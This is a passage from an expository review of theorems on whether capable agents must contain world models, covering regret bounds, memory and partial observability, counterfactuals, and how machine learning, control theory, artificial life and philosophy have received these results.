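More tries never remove the 0.03. A different margin can reduce it, but not below the average regret, because an agent with a low average may be completely wrong about a few transitions. By contrast, Richens and colleagues limit the failure rate on every goal, so their bound shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper.

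Averaging also makes the theorem weak in large environments. With 50 states, the possible outcomes of an action have an average probability of 0.02. An agent that always bets on "at most k" would then be wrong for only about 2 percent of the values of k, and its average regret over many tries would be about 0.02. Guessing that every transition probability is zero would also give an average error of 0.02. Average regret in an environment of this size must therefore be well below 0.02 before the theorem shows that the agent has learned anything.

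### What an agent must remember

Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the full state of their environment. Each test for these agents fixes a series of actions, and the agent bets on whether the observations that follow will fall in a given set.

Suppose a robot sees somebody put a key in the left or right drawer and then close both drawers, so that the room looks the same in either case. Keys sometimes get moved, so the robot will find the key in the left drawer 75 percent of the time if it was put there, and 25 percent of the time if it was put in the right. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet on the left drawer with the same probability in both. Whatever that probability is, the robot's chances of picking the worse drawer in the two cases add up to 1, so they average one half. Its average regret is then 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

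The general theorem considers a random pair of histories that end with the same observation, together with a random test. If q is the probability that the agent's memory is the same after both histories but the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ, then the average regret is at least q × c/2, where c depends on γ. When γ is 0.25, c is about 2/3, so an agent with an average regret of 0.02 can confuse histories in this way in at most 6 percent of cases.

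This partly proves that a successful agent must have something like a belief state. The memory must separate histories that call for clearly different bets, but it need not store probabilities, and it may contain any amount of other information. Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem describes the memory more exactly, but only for a regulator that plays perfectly and stores as little as possible.

Simple bets can't reveal how confident an agent should be, because an agent that should put the chance of finding the key at 60 percent makes the same bet as one that should put it at 90 percent. Nayebi therefore adds bets in which the alternative is a lottery with a known chance of winning. As the observer varies that chance, the agent's choices reveal its probability, much as Savage's urn revealed the trader's. With K different lotteries, the average squared error is at most 2 × (average regret)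 + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.02, the typical error can be as high as 0.21, so the agent's regret would have to be considerably lower for the observer to learn much.

Some of Nayebi's further results have grander names than their content justifies. One derives "informational modularity" from tests that come in separate blocks, but it shows only that the memory must keep the distinctions each block requires, which a single undivided memory could do. Another covers situations in which a hidden condition, such as whether food is scarce, reverses the right bet. The agent's memory must then keep track of that condition, and Nayebi compares the variables that do so to "functional primitives of emotion". The comparison is suggestive, but a thermostat that remembers whether it is winter would also have such a variable.

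### Questions about what would have happened

Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities is not in general enough to answer counterfactual questions (what would have happened if I had pressed the other button?). The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes these from questions about interventions (what will happen if I press this button?).

The proof amounts to comparing two machines, each with a left button, a right button and a lamp. In the first machine, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp will light, whichever button is pressed. In the second, the coin toss decides which of the two buttons will light the lamp. On both machines, each button has a 50 percent chance of working. Suppose somebody presses the left button and the lamp lights. On the first machine, the right button would have lit it too, but on the second it would not. An agent's success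 at lighting the lamp doesn't depend on which machine it has, so its choices can't show that it knows the difference.

### Goals an agent can achieve without noticing

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that may choose at random and might not see the true state. The agent must still be competent at every goal, not only on average. Its failure rate must be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two halves of every goal by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error in the recovered probabilities still shrinks to zero as the number of tries grows. For the stiff door, with 100 tries and a failure rate of 10 percent, the maximum error is about 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

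The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to true states and set no deadline. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If it moves at random, it will eventually reach the door and try it as often as necessary, and no other way of getting there gives a better chance of success. The agent needs knowledge only for the first step, when it commits itself to one half of the goal.

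Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. If everything looks the same to an agent, it can be optimal for all such goals without knowing anything about the environment. Penalizing delay might also invalidate the result. Nayebi's tests refer to observations, so they are a better guide to what an agent with limited senses has to know.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, which don't involve counting openings, are enough. The observer can ask the robot to choose between opening the door once and finding it stuck several times in a row. If the door has a 30 percent chance of opening, the probability of three straight failures is 34 percent and that of four is 24 percent. The best robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the chance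 of opening is between about 27.5 and 31.8 percent. Richens and colleagues used nearly the same comparisons in their experiment. Cifuentes proved that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### How many bits a policy carries

Goals about how often a door opens seem artificial. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that maximizes a single reward that depends on the environment's state. They ask how much someone who knows nothing about the environment would learn about it from being told the optimal policy.

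With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that always take the same action in the same state. The observer initially considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of them, which provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

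For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, which is also the number of bits needed to write the policy down as a list of actions. The theorem thus shows that the whole list is information about the environment, for any reward that is higher in some states than in others. But such an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy leaves nearly everything about it undetermined.

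The result holds even for an agent that cares only about the next step, provided that it might start in any state. This is compatible with the proof that one-step goals reveal nothing, because that proof is about individual probabilities, while this result is about which environments can be ruled out. If there are two levers, learning that the left one is better rules out half of the possible environments, but each individual probability could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

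Harwood and colleagues prove their result only for optimal agents that neither randomize nor use memory. They would like to extend it to nearly optimal agents.

### A recoverable model need not be used

The main objection to all of these theorems is that an observer may be able to recover a model from an agent's behavior even if the agent does not store the model in any recognizable form or use it to make decisions.

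A robot can act from a copied list here, much as the trading program did with its copied table of orders. Suppose somebody records the first button that a robot with an accurate model presses for each either-or goal in the procedure, and gives the list to a second robot. The second robot looks up its first move and then acts at random, which Cifuentes showed is good enough for these goals. The observer recovers the same accurate model from both robots. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to estimate, so with 100 tries for each, the list needs about 200,000 entries, which a phone could easily store.

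Richens and colleagues accept the basic point. They write that their theorem proves the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They reply that learning such a policy requires as much information as learning the model. Whoever makes the second robot still needs that information, and in this case got it from the first robot. This seems right, and it is enough to support one of their main conclusions, that nobody can train a general agent for an environment whose workings can't be learned.

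They also compare their method with probes, which are small models trained to read information from a neural network's internal activity, or activations. It can be unclear whether that information was in the network or in the probe. Their own procedure is the same for every environment, so any information it yields about a particular environment must come from the agent. They also say that a capable agent's world model must be encoded in its activations, since these determine its choices. But the observer may need 200,000 separate answers, and the activations behind any one answer need only contain what settles that answer. The full model must therefore be recoverable from the network's parameters, but it may never be active all at once.

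Researchers can test whether a network uses a model by altering the supposed model and checking whether the network's behavior changes to match. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment of this kind by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello. When they altered the network's internal representation of the board, it predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. The heater with integral action would pass a similar test, because changing its stored number changes how much heat it supplies.

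Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, since requiring an agent to adapt consistently to interventions nearly amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. But the Othello researchers observed this consistency rather than assuming it. This kind of test seems hard to replace as a way of finding out whether an agent uses a model.

Nayebi's memory theorem comes closer to describing the inside of an agent. It defines memory as whatever the agent's choices depend on when it looks back at its history, so the agent uses its memory by definition. But the theorem implies nothing about the form of that memory. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about the form a world model must take.

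A better argument against lookup tables is that they would be too big. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical table could list an answer for all of them. An agent that handles them all must work out its answers somehow, and a world model is the obvious way to do it. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it, because none of these papers limits the agent's memory or computing time. The argument is also in some tension with the proofs, which are strong partly because they need only a few simple goals, and a table can cover those. The proofs don't show that the agent has a search process, which Wentworth's version of the structural question also requires.

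### From good performance to selection

These proofs show what must be true of an agent that performs well on certain tasks. They don't describe a population, competitors or a training process. Nayebi calls the results selection theorems and writes that robust performance "selects for" predictive structure, but they are selection theorems only in Wentworth's loose sense. To predict what evolution or training will produce, one must also assume that the process reaches low regret and rewards success on tasks like these.

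Richens and Everitt write that training in many environments gives agents an incentive to learn a causal model, but that simple rewards may not be enough to teach them one. If the training data don't identify the model, the agents will fail to learn it and will also fail to adapt.

The second condition is harder to judge. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal might have to solve simple either-or navigation problems on the first attempt because a mistake could kill it, and that this alone would require a world model. But the bound is loose unless the goals are long. With ten tries at the stiff door and a failure rate of 10 percent, the estimate could be off by 0.15. Few animals face problems where the right choice depends on how often something will happen in a hundred tries.

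These theorems have an advantage over coherence theorems and the original good regulator theorem for predicting the results of training. The main ones hold for imperfect agents, so they apply even if selection stops well short of the optimum. Average regret over a set of tasks is also close to what engineers measure when they train a network. But if training could produce either the robot that plans or the robot with the copied list, the theorems give no reason to expect the one that plans.

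## How each academic field has judged the results

Machine-learning researchers have received the recent proofs about world models well, accepting them at major conferences and awarding one prize. Academics have paid much less attention to the theorems that alignment researchers published as forum posts. The direct evidence is mostly citations, conference acceptances and a few stated opinions. A lack of citations is harder to interpret, because specialists may have dismissed a theorem or never seen it.

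### Machine learning

In 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, selected the paper by Richens and Everitt for a talk. The paper also received one of 11 honorable mentions for the outstanding paper award, which went to five other papers. According to *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards* (Choi, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), a committee of eight cut 44 papers from the program chairs to about 20 and sometimes asked outside experts. The committee wrote that the paper "makes progress on laying theoretical foundations" for understanding how causal reasoning helps agents in new domains, and that it could matter to several related fields. So the committee considered the question important, but didn't say in its one-sentence comment how much of the answer was new.

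The theorem about agents with many goals appeared the next year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). Another version of the paper has "contain" in its title instead of "need", which fits the proof better because the agent might never use the model.

Other researchers have begun to extend both theorems. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, cover agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves tools and changes the products it works on. Richens and Everitt had excluded such agents. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. ICML's 2026 website lists a paper by Goyal and Yadav, *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models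 in POMDPs with episodic resets*. It covers agents that can't see the full state of their environment, provided that somebody can reset the environment and put the agent through the same history again. The resets can be approximate, which greatly reduces the number of trials needed.

These extensions are probably better evidence of interest than the prize, because researchers chose to spend their own time on the problem. At least one university, the University of Freiburg, has also taught the first paper. Its *Questions for the seminar paper "Robust agents learn causal world models"* includes questions on the main takeaway, the assumptions, and how the paper compares with the causal hierarchy theorem. That older theorem shows, roughly, that data on what happened are almost never enough to determine what would happen if somebody intervened.

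Nayebi's paper is the clearest link between the selection theorem program and academic machine learning. Its subtitle includes "Selection Theorems", and Nayebi credits Wentworth for the style of argument. It was published in 2026 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), which received 1,087 submissions that year (NUS Computing, *PhD Students Weida Li and Zhuanghua Liu Win Best Paper Runner-up Award*, 2026). That award went to a paper on an unrelated subject. Acceptance means that the referees thought Nayebi's paper worth publishing, but it doesn't show which parts they considered new.

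Nayebi claims novelty mainly for proving that predictive memory is necessary and not merely sufficient. This addresses a question that Richens and colleagues had left open about agents with limited senses. Nayebi is fairly modest about the mathematics. The main inequality is an instance of a standard one in learning theory. The tests come from predictive-state representations, which describe a system's state by the observations to expect after various actions. The bets are related to scoring rules, which statisticians use to reward accurate forecasts.

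In a forum post about the paper, Nayebi lists three main inspirations. The first was a finding in neuroscience that artificial networks trained to perform tasks well are the best predictors of brain activity. The second was a model of consciousness by the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, and the third, which Nayebi calls the "missing piece", was the ICML paper. The selection theorem program isn't on the list, but Nayebi does credit Wentworth with inspiring the modularity result, through his observation that a system's modules evolve to match those of its environment. The program therefore seems to have supplied a name, a framing and one of the questions, while most of the method came from elsewhere.

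Unlike most others in this literature, Nayebi also concludes that capable AI systems may turn out to be conscious. According to the post, though, the step from world models to conscious experience remains unproven. One reader called the results "impressive, even profound" but thought they were about computation, not consciousness.

### Artificial life and cybernetics

Researchers in artificial life have used Wentworth's criticism of the good regulator theorem more than his repair of it. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo and colleagues cite his post and Baez's for the observation that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only some good regulators. They remark that attempts to generalize the theorem often seem to need strong assumptions. They then prove their own theorem, which builds on their earlier work on when an observer can interpret a system as having beliefs.

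This may not be a judgment on Wentworth's repair, because Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that covers every good regulator, and Wentworth did not aim for one.

*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) presents their version as the modern reformulation of the theorem and applies it to abstract observers defined on hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join more than two points. The paper objects to the original theorem's assumption of perfect knowledge, which Wentworth's repair removes, but it also calls for beliefs that change over many steps.

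Other academic work has also cited the blog criticism. Ruffini lists Baez's post among the references, noting that it is included to reflect the debates about the theorem, and thanks David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute for pointing out open questions about the classical version.

Many others still accept the theorem as stated. *From Maps to Metabolism*, which counts even a thermostat as having a model, appeared in November 2026, more than ten years after Baez's post and more than five after Wentworth's. A commenter on Wentworth's post reported 1,317 citations of Conant and Ashby's paper, several hundred fewer than the more recent count, though the two figures may come from different databases.

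Another commenter's example may explain why the criticism has had so little effect. Chris Frith and Thomas Metzinger had cited the theorem to argue that people who try to avoid punishment by society are trying to regulate its behavior, and must internalize a model of its preferences to succeed. The commenter thought that some form of this argument was still plausible without the theorem. If authors mostly cite the theorem for conclusions they already find plausible, a flaw in its proof gives them little reason to change their minds.

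### Control theory

Two searches of arXiv, a website where scientists post their papers, found no control theory paper that cites Wentworth's repair. Such searches can miss papers that appear only in engineering journals.

The closest thing to a verdict from a control engineering standpoint is the exchange under Harwood's generalization of the theorem. The critic who asked for a practical example also objected that the setup doesn't include time, that the regulator gets no feedback about the outcome it produces, and that the outcome doesn't affect the system. A thermostat, by contrast, measures the temperature, changes it and measures it again. The critic concluded that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats or "all of control theory", including controllers that do build models, and called it "pretty useless, period".

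Harwood answered some of these points, saying for example that one could imagine the same situation repeating at every step, with the system remembering nothing between steps. The theorem is about the best behavior, not how a regulator learns it. Harwood also explained that the interest in this toy model came from research on agents, "not because I want to make better thermostats". The critic replied that using the available means to reach a goal is practically the definition of a control system, so anyone who studies agents does want better thermostats. Harwood granted that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might be a more accurate name, but thought it was too late to change the name after 55 years.

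The critic is right that a theorem without feedback leaves out most of what control engineers do. Wentworth had made a similar point in the comments on his repair of the original theorem, where he wrote that the original's content is trivial for feedback control, though his own version still covers only a single action.

Another commenter, who said they were not a control theorist, wondered how the field could have left "a $100 bill on the ground for decades" by never repairing Conant and Ashby's theorem. Control theorists may not have thought the repair was valuable, since they already had belief states and the internal model principle, and could design controllers and study internal models without the theorem.

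### Economics and philosophy

A search of arXiv for citations of *Why Subagents?* found one paper, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). That paper also cites *Why Not Subagents?* and Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*. It is about AI alignment, so the search found no sign that economists have taken up the committee argument. They may have done so in work the search missed, since it didn't cover economics or philosophy journals and economists often publish without posting to arXiv.

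The philosophers Thornley, Gustafsson and Bales have all taken part in the debate about coherence. Thornley also addressed specialists in *The Shutdown Problem*, subtitled "an AI engineering puzzle for decision theorists".

Philosophers mostly examine whether the coherence argument works, and that argument is much older than the selection theorem program, so their attention doesn't imply that they endorse the program. They do seem to think the argument raises worthwhile questions, such as whether the threat of exploitation is a reason to expect machines to be consistent. So far, the forums have given philosophers a new application for decision theory but few new theorems.

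### The program's supporters

Even supporters of the program have found its progress disappointing. Looking back at Wentworth's original post, Kwa reported little follow-up research and suggested that the problem might be "too hard for where the field is right now". He added that research on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favor some solutions over others, didn't seem to have good applications yet either. He still valued the main lesson he took from the post, that any argument about coherence should end in a claim about selection. Another reader called the program one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to systems produced by machine learning.

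The forum's own records fit Kwa's impression. Twenty posts listed under its tag Selection Theorems break down by year as follows:

| Year | Posts |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 |
| 2022 | 8 |
| 2023 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 |
| 2025 | 3 |
| 2026 | 1 |

The count is only a rough guide, since Harwood's generalization of the good regulator theorem isn't among the twenty. But forum writers have also shifted much of their recent effort to understanding theorems that academics proved. Both posts from 2024 explain the paper by Richens and Everitt, and two of the three from 2025 explain the internal model principle.

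One of the two posts from 2024 is *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, by the forum user Dalcy. It explains the intuition behind the proof, which is that an agent that can control a variable it cares about despite disturbances must know what affects that variable, what affects those causes, and so on back through its environment. Nayebi recommends this summary in the post about the UAI paper, so at least one academic in the field reads such explanations.

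Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem has the highest score of the twenty posts, 158 points, compared with 136 for the post that started the program. One commenter thought the mathematics was "probably" fairly trivial, but that mathematics rarely reveals something so important about the world. The commenter wanted a published paper applying the theorem to neural networks, because people would want to cite it in arguments about AI.

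Wentworth replied that he was unlikely to write the paper soon. The repair had been a side project, and he was more interested in when a regulator's model shares the system's structure and not only its behavior. He offered to help anyone else who wanted to write it, and said that applying the theorem to neural networks would take real technical work. The commenter suggested a grant to hire a coauthor. Wentworth thought the money would be easy to get but didn't want the trouble of hiring someone.

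### Why the forum theorems have had little academic uptake

One possible explanation is that specialists already knew the results or would find them easy. There is good evidence for this in the case of Wentworth's and Harwood's regulator theorems, which rest on facts that statisticians and information theorists have long known.

A theorem with a simple proof can still be influential. Conant and Ashby's proof is short, yet researchers cite it widely, and UAI accepted Nayebi's paper although its main inequality was standard. An easy proof can succeed if it answers a question readers care about and is published where they will look for it.

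The forum theorems mostly did not appear in journals or at conferences. Wentworth's exchange about the unwritten paper is direct evidence that he didn't plan to submit his repair to either. Harwood, Faustino and Altair's paper on how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment came out in 2026, and Nayebi cited it the same year. No comparable citation of Harwood's forum post on the regulator theorem is easy to find. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 paper also contains a more original theorem. Authors tend to write up their best results as papers, so better results may explain part of the advantage that papers seem to have.

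It is less plausible that academics don't read the forums, since Virgo and colleagues cite Wentworth, Nayebi cites him and posts there, and Gustafsson joined a discussion under a forum post. But researchers who don't already know the forums may not find the relevant posts. The commenter who wondered about the $100 bill quickly searched the academic literature for critiques of Conant and Ashby and found no good ones, and the critique they quoted was on Baez's blog. An author who relied on such a search could easily conclude that nobody disputed the theorem, which may be why papers still cite it without reservation.

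The fields probably differ in their judgments mainly because their researchers ask different questions. Machine-learning researchers had long disagreed about whether agents need a model of their environment, and Richens and colleagues open their abstract with that question. Theorems that bear on it soon won a prize, led to extensions and were covered in a university seminar. Control engineers want to design controllers that work, which they can do without knowing whether every successful regulator must contain a model. Economists usually want to predict choices and prices, and they rarely need to know whether a market or a person literally contains a committee to do that.

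The explanations also have different weight for different theorems. It is well documented that Wentworth's repair uses familiar mathematics and has no paper, and either fact might have been enough to limit its influence. Economists would probably find most of the committee argument familiar, given their earlier work on incomplete preferences, but this is an inference from their publications, since none of them has commented on it on record. Kwa's suggestion that the problem is too hard applies to neither theorem, because both already exist. It could explain why nobody has yet proved the more ambitious theorems Wentworth hoped for, about what is inside an agent.
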